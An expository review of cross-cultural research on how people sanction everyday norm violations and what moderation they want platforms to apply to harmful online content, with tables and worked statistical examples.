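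Some of the negative correlation is an artefact. Because everyone's ratings have the same average, a person who rates gossip higher must rate something else lower. If ratings of the acts and of the four responses were otherwise unrelated and varied equally, this constraint alone would produce correlations of about −0.25 between any two of them, or −0.33 with doing nothing held constant. The −0.27 between ostracism and verbal confrontation could be entirely artificial. The correlations for gossip are too strong to be explained this way alone, though gossip and the angry remark may really be only fairly mildly opposed. The −0.72 is the least likely to be an artefact, because the measure of physical confrontation uses only two of the 50 ratings and so has less influence on the average. The general pattern remained when Eriksson and colleagues scored each sanction relative to doing nothing.

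One possible reason gossip differs is that, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, it takes place between other people, whereas confrontation and avoidance change how a person treats the violator. People who dislike punishment may not think of gossip as punishment, and may use it more where open punishment has become less acceptable. Social networks could also matter. In a close-knit community, the cousin who hears the complaint about the headphones probably knows the man and may resent hearing it, while a listener in a large city is less likely to have met him. Finally, norms about gossip may have more to do with the free exchange of information than with enforcing rules.

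Ethnographic records support the same conclusion. *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo et al., 2024), a review of 28 comparative studies, describes an analysis of such records from 131 societies. Records from more stratified societies contained less evidence of punishment through reputation and more evidence of executions. In the 57-country survey, approval of gossip was likewise lower in countries where people accept large differences in power (a correlation of −0.43).

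### Income, gender equality and tightness

The researchers compared each country's metanorms with its other characteristics. A positive number in the table means that approval of the response is higher in countries where the characteristic is stronger.

| Characteristic of the country | Physical confrontation | Verbal confrontation | Ostracism | Gossip | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | −0.67 | −0.36 | −0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
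| Gender equality | −0.72 | −0.11 | −0.58 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Acceptance of homosexuality, divorce, abortion and suicide | −0.76 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Tightness | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.37 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Perceived threats to society | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.36 |

People in richer and more gender-equal countries approve less of physical confrontation and ostracism, and more of gossip and of letting violations pass. Income alone accounts for 45% of the variance in approval of physical confrontation and about a third of the variance in approval of gossip. The survey cannot show that people move from approving of confrontation to approving of gossip as they grow richer, because it measured each country only once and the characteristics in the table are strongly correlated: richer countries, for example, are usually also more gender-equal.

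The tightness row shows that people in tight cultures are more favourable to force and ostracism but, surprisingly, no more favourable to an angry remark to the violator. Perceived threats, which are supposed to make cultures tight, had no clear relation to any sanction.

It has also become less clear what tightness scores measure. Eriksson and colleagues took their tightness questions from Gelfand. *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences*, an analysis of about 25,000 people in 83 societies, reports a correlation of only 0.10 between perceived tightness and the strictness of norms, compared with 0.55 in Gelfand's study. If that is right, people approve of physical confrontation more in countries where they think norms are strong, which may have little to do with how many things they actually object to.

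The link with individualism is even less certain. In the survey, people in individualistic countries approved less of confrontation and ostracism, and an earlier study of eight Western countries had similar results. But Molho and colleagues also review a meta-analysis and a separate survey that found no relation to individualism. The meta-analysis covered experiments in 26 countries in which players could reject an unfair split of money at their own expense, and the separate survey measured willingness to punish in 76 countries. Judging a punishment appropriate is evidently different from being willing to pay to carry it out.

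### What the finding covers

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that metanorms were "consistent within countries" and "largely independent of the domain" of the violation. This conclusion applies only to sanctions for acts that seem equally wrong, because the model removes differences in how wrong the acts seem before making comparisons.

A country can still be stricter about some things than others. Sweden is very permissive about sex and gender roles, yet *Domain-specific tightness* (Eriksson, Hazin and colleagues, 2022) found that people see it as tighter than the United States on how one may talk about other groups and on considerate behaviour in public. Swedes are therefore probably less relaxed about insults to a minority than a company would guess from their attitudes to sex alone. The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies also found that a country's strictness depends on the act.

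A company could conceivably use what it learned about a country's preferred sanctions for one rule when enforcing other rules, at least for the sanctions that proved consistent. It would still need to find out, for each rule, what people there consider a violation and how bad they think it is.

The evidence that subgroups have similar metanorms comes from comparing students with non-students and, in ten countries, students in different cities. All the sites were urban locations with universities, so the survey could not show whether a farmer and a law student in the same country disagree about ostracism more than two law students in different countries do.

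### Mild offences and imagined onlookers

Nobody gets hurt in the main scenarios. The researchers limit their conclusion about doing nothing to fairly minor violations, and approval of inaction fell as the acts got worse. Platforms also deal with threats, fraud and incitement, for which a national preference for not responding might shrink or disappear.

National differences persist in more serious cases, where someone has been harmed. *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation* (Ye and Wang, 2025) used realistic judicial scenarios and found that Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to punish the offender and to compensate the victim. Differences in individualistic and collectivistic values helped to account for both gaps. The 57-country survey did not include compensation, since its only options were to act against the violator or do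 nothing. The dead woman's family might care less about punishing the man than about receiving an apology.

Molho and colleagues describe an experiment in ten societies. In all of them, people thought deliberate offences deserved more punishment than accidental ones, but the size of the difference varied considerably. Two countries could therefore agree about how to respond to a malicious post but disagree about one that its author thought was harmless.

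The scenarios also did not specify who was responding. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people about 450 everyday violations taken from Reddit, and varied how well the onlooker knew the violator. Direct confrontation made up 35% of the responses for family and close friends, 12.5% for acquaintances and colleagues, and 8% for strangers. Doing nothing rose from 22% for family and close friends to 60% for strangers. If people in one country picture the man at the funeral as a relative and people elsewhere picture a stranger, they could answer the 57-country survey differently even if they hold the same metanorm.

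Rai and colleagues also asked separately what onlookers would do and what they should do. People expected gossip but did not endorse it. This difference makes it hard to infer a country's metanorms from its behaviour, on a platform or elsewhere. Many posts shaming a stranger may show only that shaming is common, not that people approve of it.

The same researchers asked six language models these questions, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The models predicted sanctions where people expected inaction, and they matched people's answers less closely as the onlooker and the violator became more distant. When asked what onlookers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. Newer models have since been released, but companies that leave enforcement to a model have reason to check whether the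 one they use has the same bias.

Eriksson and colleagues found that in countries where people approved of a sanction more, they also reported using it more. The correlation was 0.60 for gossip and 0.49 for avoidance. Reported use of confrontation in general correlated at 0.40 with approval of verbal confrontation and at 0.49 with approval of physical confrontation. However, the same people answered both sets of questions, and someone who thinks confrontation is shameful has a reason to forget having done it. Carelessness is a smaller worry, because the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded everyone who failed or skipped the checks on attention and understanding, more than a fifth of the sample.

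### Anger and disgust

The participants had also ticked the emotions they felt about each violation. Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues (2024) analysed these unpublished answers from 17,774 people in 56 of the countries in *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*. The researchers who planned the analysis registered their hypotheses before they had access to the data. Because the answers come from the same survey, the results extend the original study but do not replicate it.

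People who felt angry or disgusted about an act approved more of confrontation and ostracism, and slightly more of gossip. Anger predicted approval of confrontation better than disgust did in all but two countries. For ostracism, disgust was the better predictor in 32 countries and anger in 24.

The link between people's emotions and their judgements was stronger in societies that place more value on individual autonomy. Andersson and colleagues measured this value by asking which qualities children should learn. Independence and determination counted towards autonomy, while obedience and religious faith counted against it. The share of variation in people's judgements that their emotions could explain in each country correlated with autonomy at 0.63. The researchers suggest that people who rely less on tradition and authority rely more on their own feelings. This fits the data, but they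 concede that it is unclear what a religious authority would say about an act such as reading a newspaper at the cinema.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. A mourner may want to scold the man because she is angry, or she may feel entitled to her anger because scolding is acceptable where she lives. The pattern also looks different when people describe how they actually responded. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, anger went with stronger punishment of every kind, while disgust went with a stronger motivation to gossip in particular. Perhaps disgust makes people want to gossip without making them think it is right.

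### Asking again during the pandemic

A few months after the original survey, COVID-19 provided an unplanned test of how stable its results were. In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the questionnaire in 43 of the countries between March and July 2020, sampling the same populations. The two rounds together had 30,431 valid respondents.

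The theory of tight and loose cultures predicts that a shared threat makes people approve more of punishment. Average approval of sanctions rose from 2.15 to 2.17, which was not statistically significant. Approval of ostracism rose by about 0.03 points, and approval of gossip fell by 0.02. Handwashing norms, however, became stricter in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data, so the questionnaire could detect change.

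This is good evidence that the averages were not peculiar to one year, though the world average could stay stable even if countries' relative positions changed. For tightness, Andrighetto and colleagues did compare those positions over time, and found that scores from 2019 correlated at 0.89 with Gelfand's from 2000 to 2003. A few months of pandemic is also a short time for a culture to change, and any flaws in the original questions would have remained in the repeat.

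Both rounds asked about one individual responding to another, whereas a moderator acts for an organisation. An earlier experiment by Eriksson and others, which Molho and colleagues review, suggests this could matter. Students in eight countries, some individualistic and some collectivistic, consistently thought it more appropriate for a group to punish a violator together than for one person to do it alone. People who would disapprove of one mourner scolding the man might accept a rebuke from the whole family. It is unclear whether they would also accept one from a company in California.

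## Which online content people judge worst and what they want done about it

The surveys of mourners and library-goers cover behavior that people don't expect Facebook to police, so they don't show what people want from a platform. Researchers have since asked social media users in eight countries how bad different kinds of content are, and users in ten countries what a platform should do about one hateful post.

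### Putting a price on harm

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, with a little over 200 in each country. The researchers drew 66 types of harmful content, ranging from clickbait to terrorism, from the written rules of several platforms. Each participant saw short scenarios for a random half of these types, such as one in which somebody posts on Facebook that people from a certain country are insects.

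For each scenario, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. The fine measures how much punishment the post deserves, and the spending measures how urgent its removal is. Participants could enter any number, including zero. The researchers preferred money to a five-point scale because someone who had already given a cruel insult the top rating, "extremely upsetting", could not rate a video of child abuse any higher.

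A fine of 1,000 is worth far more in dollars than in Vietnamese dong, and some participants entered absurdly large sums. Jiang and colleagues therefore capped the highest 5% of answers and rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. A country's severity score for a type of content is the average of the scaled fines and the scaled removal budgets.

The rescaling makes people's answers comparable but loses information. Someone whose fines ranged from $0 to $1,000 and someone whose fines ranged from $500 to $1,000 both end up with answers from 0 to 550,000, although only the first thought that some of the content deserved no fine. The scores therefore show which content people consider worse than other content, but not which content they would allow.

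### What ten ranks are worth

Within each country, the researchers sorted the 66 types from mildest to worst and fitted a curve to the scores:

$$y = A\,e^{kx}$$

Here *y* is the severity score and *x* is the position in the order, from 1 for the mildest type to 66 for the worst. *A* sets the curve's starting height, and *k* sets how fast it climbs. Each step up the order multiplies severity by the same factor, so moving up ten places multiplies it by *e* to the power 10*k*, where *e* is about 2.718. That works out to 1.34 in the United States, where *k* is 0.029, and 1.16 in India, where *k* is 0.015.

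| | *A* | *k* | Ten places higher | Curve at the mildest type | Curve at the worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28,545 | 0.029 | 34% more severe | 29,400 | 193,500 |
| India | 72,922 | 0.015 | 16% more severe | 74,000 | 196,300 |

The two curves end at almost the same height but differ at the mild end. Indian participants may have taken clickbait and spam more seriously. But the Indian curve would also be flatter if participants there disagreed more about which content is worst, because that would bring the averages for all 66 types closer together.

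Jiang and colleagues found this exponential growth in all eight countries and regard it as a principle for deciding what to moderate first. However, scores sorted from lowest to highest will always rise. Only the shape of the rise could be informative, and the curves don't fit closely enough to distinguish exponential growth from a straight line. They accounted for between 89% and 95% of the variance, depending on the country. A straight line would account for about 95% of the variance in a perfect exponential curve as steep as the American one, and about 98% for one as shallow as India's.

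The fitted curve also understates the ratio between the top and bottom of the ranking. American participants gave child exploitation imagery an average rating of about 258,600 and clickbait about 17,500, a ratio of nearly 15 to 1. The curve gives a ratio of 6.6 to 1.

The ratio also depends heavily on the question. When the same Americans rated how upsetting each type was on a five-point scale, child exploitation imagery scored 4.68 and clickbait 2.48, less than twice as much, and severity rose in nearly a straight line in every country. Jiang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the scale's upper limit. But people may also think about money in multiples, raising a fine from 10 to 100 to 1,000 when they only mean "worse" and "worse again". The researchers suggest that a company could use such ratios to help allocate its moderators, counting one case of child exploitation imagery as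 so many cases of spam. That would be risky, because two reasonable ways of asking give ratios of 2 and 15.

### Where the rankings diverge

The order is more trustworthy than the distances, and countries agreed on its top and bottom. *Toward a Multi-stakeholder Perspective for Improving Online Content Moderation* (Jiang, 2020) reports an earlier analysis of the same survey that also included participants from Europe and Spanish-speaking Latin America. In all ten places, the four types of content judged worst involved mass murder, child exploitation, the sale of human organs, human trafficking or terrorism. Clickbait came last everywhere except Egypt and Vietnam, where it was second to last.

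The countries disagreed about the content types in the middle of the ranking. The largest gap between a type's highest and lowest national rank was 45 places out of 66, for both "minor sexualization" and depictions of self-injury. The gap was 43 places for marijuana sales, adult sexual activity and sexually explicit language. For 18 of the 66 types it was at least 33 places, so each of these was in the worse half of at least one country's list and the milder half of at least one other's.

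Participants in Vietnam and Indonesia ranked marijuana sales relatively high, while those in Brazil and the United States ranked them low. Egyptians ranked the sharing of intimate images without consent high and pictures of mutilated bodies low. Harassment ranked relatively high in Turkey and low in Egypt, so Turkish users would probably consider the clip mocking the man at the funeral more serious than Egyptian users would.

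Some of the agreement at the top and bottom of the ranking is simple arithmetic. A type of content can rank near the top overall only if nearly every country puts it there, but it can rank in the middle either because every country finds it middling or because half find it terrible and half find it trivial. Arithmetic doesn't explain why child exploitation and terrorism in particular rank near the top in countries as different as Egypt and Brazil.

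The gap for minor sexualization seems odd given that agreement. The scenario was a photo of a minor in a sexual pose. One participant may have pictured a seventeen-year-old copying a dance video and another a small child posed by an adult, and the professional translators' wording may have influenced what people pictured. Jiang and colleagues collected no evidence on why countries' rankings differed, and they warn against using cultural stereotypes as an explanation.

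### The case against a single set of rules

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their results support adapting moderation to each country rather than using "one-size-fits-all" rules. They write that there was much more disagreement than agreement, but their correlations suggest milder disagreement. Correlations between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). A type of content typically differed by about 16 places between the Egyptian and Vietnamese rankings and 9 places between the Indian and Filipino ones, compared with 27 for two randomly ordered lists.

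Chance accounts for part of these differences, because each type received only about 100 ratings per country. The two countries with the most similar rankings, India and the Philippines, give a rough idea of how large that part could be. If people in both countries held identical views and their rankings differed only through sampling error, that error would typically move a type by about six places. If the other six rankings were equally noisy, the gap between a type's highest and lowest rank would average about 18 places even if all eight countries agreed completely. A gap of 45 places is hard to explain by chance, but many of the smaller gaps are not. Even the largest gaps describe only the two most extreme countries.

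The researchers also sorted the eight countries into five clusters and raised the possibility of moderating by country group. The clusters are weak, with a silhouette coefficient of 0.13 out of a possible 1. This coefficient measures how much closer the members of a group are to one another than to the nearest other group. Egypt and Turkey each form a cluster of their own. As confirmation, the researchers point out that rankings within a cluster always correlated above 0.8, but the Philippines' rankings also correlated above 0.8 with those of four of the six countries outside its cluster.

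Jiang's earlier analysis included two more regions and used a different clustering method. Its best solutions had three or four groups, and it grouped Egypt with India and the Philippines. If a company assigned policies to countries based on these clusters, its treatment of Egyptians would depend on its choice of algorithm.

Disagreement about ranking would be a weak argument for different rules even if it were measured perfectly. Facebook's Community Standards already covered every type of content on the list, and people who disagree about whether arson is worse than burglary can still want laws against both. The survey measures severity, so it bears most directly on which posts a platform should review first and perhaps on how heavy the penalties should be. The rescaling removed most of the evidence about whether Egyptians and Vietnamese would prohibit different things.

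Jiang and colleagues caution that ordinary users may not recognise a harm they have never encountered. Depictions of eating disorders, for instance, ranked low in the United States, possibly because some people see only a thin person. The researchers also caution that their list came from platforms' existing rules, written largely from an American point of view, so it could not include harms that are well known in Hanoi, for example, but absent from those rules. One remedy is to start locally, as Chew, Soon and Kaur (2025) did in *Online Harms in Singapore* by drawing up a typology of harms for that country before assessing how severe people there considered them to be.

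### One queue in three orders

A ranking of this kind would matter most in the review queue. For example, five reported posts might be waiting for a reviewer: a scam, a post that encourages self-injury, a violent video, an advertisement for marijuana and a sexually explicit message. Jiang and colleagues grouped their 66 types into broader topics and give each topic's median rank in each country, where 1 is the worst. The table shows the rank of each invented post's topic, first in the pooled sample and then in the two countries whose rankings were least alike.

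| Post | Pooled rank | Pooled order | Egyptian rank | Egyptian order | Vietnamese rank | Vietnamese order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 15.5 | 1st | 22 | 2nd | 15 | 1st |
| Self-injury | 28.5 | 2nd | 31.5 | 3rd | 40.5 | 4th |
| Violent video | 31 | 3rd | 43 | 4th | 40 | 3rd |
| Marijuana advertisement | 31.5 | 4th | 48.5 | 5th | 23 | 2nd |
| Sexually explicit message | 36 | 5th | 21.5 | 1st | 43.5 | 5th |

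A reviewer with time for only two posts would see the scam and the self-injury post if they followed the pooled queue. The top two posts are the sexual message and the scam in the Egyptian ranking, and the scam and the marijuana advertisement in the Vietnamese ranking. The reviewer would therefore miss one of the top two posts for each country. The pooled queue also puts the sexual message last, although Egyptians would put it first.

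The fitted curves give a rough estimate of these differences in severity. In Egypt, where *k* is 0.024, the neglected sexual message ranks ten places above the self-injury post that replaced it, so Egyptians regard it as about 27% more severe. In Vietnam, where *k* is 0.031, the marijuana advertisement ranks 17.5 places above the self-injury post, which makes it about 72% more severe.

Those differences shrink when the order also depends on factors such as how fast a post is spreading. If a company multiplied severity by expected views, a self-injury post spreading twice as fast as the marijuana advertisement would come first even by the Vietnamese ranking. National rankings would then matter mainly for posts that are otherwise similar. They would hardly affect the front of a real queue, because terrorism and child exploitation would come first in any of the eight countries.

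The topics are also broad. "Sexual content", for example, covers both solicitation and crude language. The two researchers who sorted the types into topics acknowledge that they did so from a mostly American perspective.

On the other hand, separate queues would be an easy way to respect national differences. The company would not have to rewrite any rule, and a mistake would delay a review instead of deleting something harmless, though the delay could still be serious. A post that encourages self-injury is just as dangerous to a reader in Vietnam, even though people there rank it lower, so a company would have reason to overrule the public on some types of content and not on others.

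### A hateful post in ten countries

In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) asked 13,475 people in ten countries what they want a platform to do with a post once a reviewer sees it, which a ranking doesn't show. They set quotas for age, gender and education, so their samples are more like the general population than the student samples in the surveys of everyday norms.

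All participants read the same short post, translated into the main language of their country. It called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded that they be punished. The researchers adapted it from an example that Twitter, now X, had used to illustrate what its rules forbid, and they left out slang and details about the author so that it would mean much the same in Greece as in Brazil. They told each participant, at random, that the post attacked someone because of their skin colour or ethnic group, their gender, or their sexual orientation. Participants then chose whether the platform should leave the post alone, label it, reduce its reach, remove it permanently or suspend the account.

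Overall, 72% chose hard moderation (removal or suspension), 21% chose soft moderation (a label or reduced reach) and 7% would have left the post alone.

| Country | Hard moderation | Soft moderation | No moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Brazil | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| South Africa | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Germany | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Australia | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 21% | 8% |
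| Slovakia | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Sweden | 66% | 23% | 10% |
| Greece | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| United States | 56% | 29% | 14% |

In each of the ten countries, including the United States, a majority would support a company that removed this post everywhere. Removal would still go against the wishes of nearly half of the company's American users and fewer than a fifth of its French users. Theocharis and colleagues describe both the United States and Sweden as unusual, but support for hard moderation is about the same in Sweden as in Greece. Swedes differ only in being somewhat more willing to leave the post alone.

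The target of the post mattered much less than the respondent's country. Support for hard moderation was 74% when the post attacked an ethnic group, 72% for sexual orientation and 69% for gender. The differences were larger in a few countries. Among Americans, support was about 60% for the other two targets but 48% for gender, and among Swedes it was 12 points lower for gender than for sexual orientation. The wording may have contributed, because the post attacked someone "of a different gender" from the attacker, so readers could imagine a woman abusing men.

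The researchers deliberately chose an extreme post because they expected any differences it produced to be robust. A company can therefore learn little about milder posts from the high overall support. The caption on the funeral clip is insulting but doesn't call anyone an animal, and there may be no country where a majority would want it removed.

### Free speech and politics within countries

Before they saw the post, participants placed themselves on two scales, one from political left to right and the other from a strong preference for freedom of speech to a strong preference for protection from harm. Theocharis and colleagues compared people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of each scale in their country.

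In most countries, people on the right were less likely to choose hard moderation. The gap was 14 points in France and 24 in the United Kingdom. Slovakia and South Africa had no clear gap, so the American picture of moderation as a left-wing cause does not apply everywhere.

The free-speech scale predicted answers in all ten countries. The gap between the most harm-averse respondents and those most committed to free speech ranged from 11 points in Slovakia to about 30 in Sweden and the United States. The American gap is slightly larger than the 26 points between the average American and the average French respondent, so knowing that a user is American is a poor guide to what that user wants. If the American gap is roughly symmetrical around the national average, about 71% of the most harm-averse Americans want the post or the account removed, the same as the British average, compared with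 about 41% of those most committed to free speech.

Theocharis and colleagues infer that people's deeper values shape their preferences more than the target does, and that this divide cuts across national cultures. One weakness is that the two questions overlap. Someone who says that protection from harm matters more than free speech has nearly said that platforms should remove harmful posts, so we should expect the two answers to agree.

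National traditions still seem to matter. When choosing their countries, the researchers classed the legal systems of France, South Africa, Germany and Brazil as putting human dignity first, and those of the United States and Sweden as putting liberty first. The four dignity countries have the four highest figures for hard moderation, and the two liberty countries are among the three lowest. Six countries are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is consistent with people picking up their views about speech partly from the law they grow up under. If so, a country's tradition could shape its citizens' opinions partly through their individual values.

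A platform's users aren't a cross-section of the country. Older people were more favourable to hard moderation, and heavy social media users were less so. Facebook users were more likely to want it than X users. Two companies that followed their own users' wishes might therefore have different rules in the same country.

### Bans and the norms about ostracism

A suspension resembles ostracism, which Eriksson and colleagues' 57-country survey found that people in richer countries considered less appropriate. Responses to the hateful post fit that pattern only loosely. Brazil and South Africa, the two lowest-income countries in the experiment, ranked near the top in support for hard moderation, but so did France. The United States, also rich, ranked at the bottom.

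This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Income accounted for only about 14% of the differences between countries in approval of ostracism, so two rich countries can still differ considerably. The measures also differ, because hard moderation includes both suspending an account, which excludes a person, and removing a post, which does not. A French participant who wanted the post deleted counts the same as one who wanted its author banned.

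The most important difference is that Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how wrong people in each country thought the act was, while Theocharis and colleagues did not ask participants how bad they found the post. Americans may have been less willing to remove the post because they dislike removal, or because the post shocked them less. A company would need to know which, because if Americans dislike removal in general, it could use labels more for many kinds of violation in the United States. If they only find this kind of post less bad, the result doesn't show how they want a platform to deal with fraud.

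Evidence on other content points towards the second explanation. Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues (2023), in *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, surveyed 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean islands. Participants imagined four experiences: someone spreads rumours about them on social media, shares sexual photos of them taken without permission, insults them, or sends them malicious messages from fake accounts. They rated how harmful each would be and how desirable seven remedies would be.

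Americans gave the lowest harm ratings, averaging 2.79 on a five-point scale. Russians averaged 2.80, and Colombians gave the highest ratings, averaging 3.98. People everywhere considered the sexual photos very harmful. Other countries differed from the United States more over insults and rumours, and especially over damage to a family's reputation.

American reluctance to remove content seems to be about offensive speech more than about removal itself. Of the kinds of harassment, Americans rated removal low only for insults, where people in most other countries favoured all seven remedies more than Americans did. For the rumours, the photos and the malicious messages, most countries were less favourable than the United States to removing content, labelling it or banning the offender. They were more favourable to payment, a public apology, a negative rating and publishing the offender's name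 and photograph.

Schoenebeck and colleagues urge caution in comparing particular countries, because they recruited through different channels and the samples were not representative. But a national habit of giving high ratings could not by itself make people in a country rate payment higher than Americans do and removal lower, so the contrast between remedies is harder to dismiss than the overall averages.

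Across the whole sample, removal was still the most popular remedy, averaging 4.18 out of 5, followed by banning at 4.07 and labelling at 4.00. Apologies averaged 3.72 and payment 3.16. The international comparison shows that platforms have built mainly the remedies that Americans favour. Facebook, for example, has no feature for apologies. The man at the funeral might be glad to see the clip removed but still feel that the person who posted it owes him an apology.

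Attitudes to removal within a country can also vary with the type of content. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* summarises the wider survey that included the experiment. In that survey, 79% of people wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. Support was highest in Slovakia, Germany and Brazil, at 86% each, though Slovakia ranked only seventh of the ten countries for hard moderation of the hateful post. The two questions took different forms, so the comparison is loose, but a company relying on Slovaks' answers about the hateful post would have underestimated how much they object to incitement. The United States ranked low on both questions, with 63% for removing incitement. Americans were also the most likely to say that users should be free to post offensive content to criticise groups, although only 29% did.

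The survey also asked who should be mainly responsible for making social media safe. Overall, 35% chose the platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments. Germans and French people were the most likely to choose governments, at 37%, compared with 14% of Slovaks. Among Swedes, 39% chose individual citizens. In France, where support for removing the post or suspending its author was highest, only 29% chose the platforms. Many French users may want the post removed but resent an American company making that decision.

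## How far people within one country agree

Americans with opposite views on free speech disagreed more about the hateful post than the average American and the average French respondent did. If that is typical, a rule written for one country will displease many people there.

### Splitting the variation

Suppose five people in each of two countries rate the post mocking the man at the funeral, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate).

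| Country | Ratings | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| H | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it is 2 inside each country. The two national averages each lie half a point from the overall mean of 3.5, so the variance between the countries is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-country part as a share of the total:

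$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 2} = 0.11$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.11, which means that 11% of the variation in answers is between the countries and 89% is within them. The ICC would be 1 if everyone agreed with their compatriots, and 0 if nationality did not help predict people's answers.

The one-point gap between G and H is sizable, about as large as the gap the survey of everyday norms implied between Ethiopia and Sweden for ordinary laughter. Yet if we pick one person from each country at random, the person from H gives the higher rating only 60% of the time. The person from G does so 24% of the time, and the rest are ties.

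Now suppose that anyone who gives the post at least a 4 wants it left up. That is two people in G and three in H. If each country's majority decides, the platform removes the post in G and keeps it in H, which satisfies six of the ten people. A single rule for both countries would satisfy five, whether the platform kept the post or removed it, so separate rules satisfy one more person.

### What surveys of values find

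In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies of cultural values, such as how readily people accept unequal power and whether they put themselves or their group first. Across four such values, 79–84% of the variance lay within countries rather than between them.

These figures probably make countries look more uniform than they are. Each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students, which hid any disagreement among its members. In analyses of individual answers, differences between countries account for a smaller share of the variance. Geert Hofstede, the psychologist whose framework all these studies used, reported that country of residence explained 4.2% of the variance in his own survey, and a later reanalysis of his data put it at 1–7%.

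Individual answers, by contrast, make disagreement look greater than it is. Someone who ticks 3 on Monday might tick 4 on Tuesday, and if each person is surveyed only once, this variation looks like disagreement between people.

Views about behaviour may be more closely tied to nationality than values in general are. In Gelfand's study, nationality accounted for 31% of the variance in how many everyday acts people found inappropriate, though averaging each person's 180 ratings would have removed much of the random variation. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) reached a compatible result in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, using three other sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter. Only conformity values, which concern obeying rules and not upsetting others, looked like good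 candidates for values shared within a culture.

Agreement also depends on the topic. *A New Way to Look at the Data* reports that similarities between groups of people are much larger than differences on a wide range of measures, but that countries are relatively dissimilar on personal moral issues. In values surveys, these are usually matters such as divorce and homosexuality. The paper also suggests that many groups would have similar norms about whether it is appropriate to joke about a religion or burn its scriptures, but might have different metanorms, disagreeing about whether such acts deserve corporal or capital punishment.

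Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They found that values emphasising tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The parallel changes in American and British attitudes are compatible with this, since both countries are in the rich Western group. The divergence suggests that nationality predicts opinions about, say, a post celebrating a gay wedding better than it did forty years ago, unless disagreement within countries has grown just as fast.

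### The dispute over nations

Taras and colleagues also tested other ways of grouping people. Grouping them into seven categories of occupation explained about half the variance in acceptance of unequal power, much more than grouping them into 32 countries and regions did. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. But country explained more of the variance in whether people value competition over care and quality of life (18.5%, compared with 12.8% for occupation). Age and gender explained very little of the variance in any of the four values.

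Corruption and economic freedom did better than country on several values, but this is weaker evidence against grouping people by nation than it appears. Everyone in a country has the same national corruption score at any given time, so grouping people by that score is another way of grouping countries. It can do better than nationality here presumably because the scores change over the decades and because the researchers had merged some countries, such as the Arab ones, into a single region.

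In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend using the nation as a unit for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so researchers should look at averages, in which individual quirks cancel out. When they averaged answers to the World Values Survey by town or region, most of the remaining variation was between nations.

This can happen in the invented countries G and H. Suppose researchers survey 50 people in each of many towns, and the towns within each country do not really differ. The variance of the town averages around the national average is then 2 divided by 50, or 0.04. The variance between the countries is still 0.25, so nationality accounts for 0.25 out of 0.29, or 86%, of the variance in town averages. It accounts for only 11% of the variance among individuals, even though the people and their views are the same.

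The two camps are therefore partly answering different questions. A company can rely on the 86% figure to forecast how many complaints a new policy will bring from each town, but it has only the 11% figure for predicting whether a particular user would object to a particular post.

Researchers also dispute whether groups within a country resemble one another. In 2012, Michael Minkov and Hofstede used software to group regions by the similarity of their average values, without giving it each region's country. In seven sub-Saharan African countries, the software grouped 58 of 64 regions with the other regions of their own country. Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, objects that this test can hide real differences. If two ethnic groups with opposite values are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the same average.

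He repeated the exercise with ethnic and language groups in place of regions, using Afrobarometer, a survey of African public opinion. Of 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 67% clustered with others from their own country. All nine of Botswana's groups fell into one cluster, but Uganda's 14 were spread over nine.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Ugandans differ greatly from one another, because where neighbouring countries have similar averages, a small difference can match a group to the wrong country. The questions are also an imperfect measure of culture. They include how well the president is performing and whether the respondent owns a television. People may give similar answers simply because they live under the same president, or different answers because the president belongs to a particular ethnic group.

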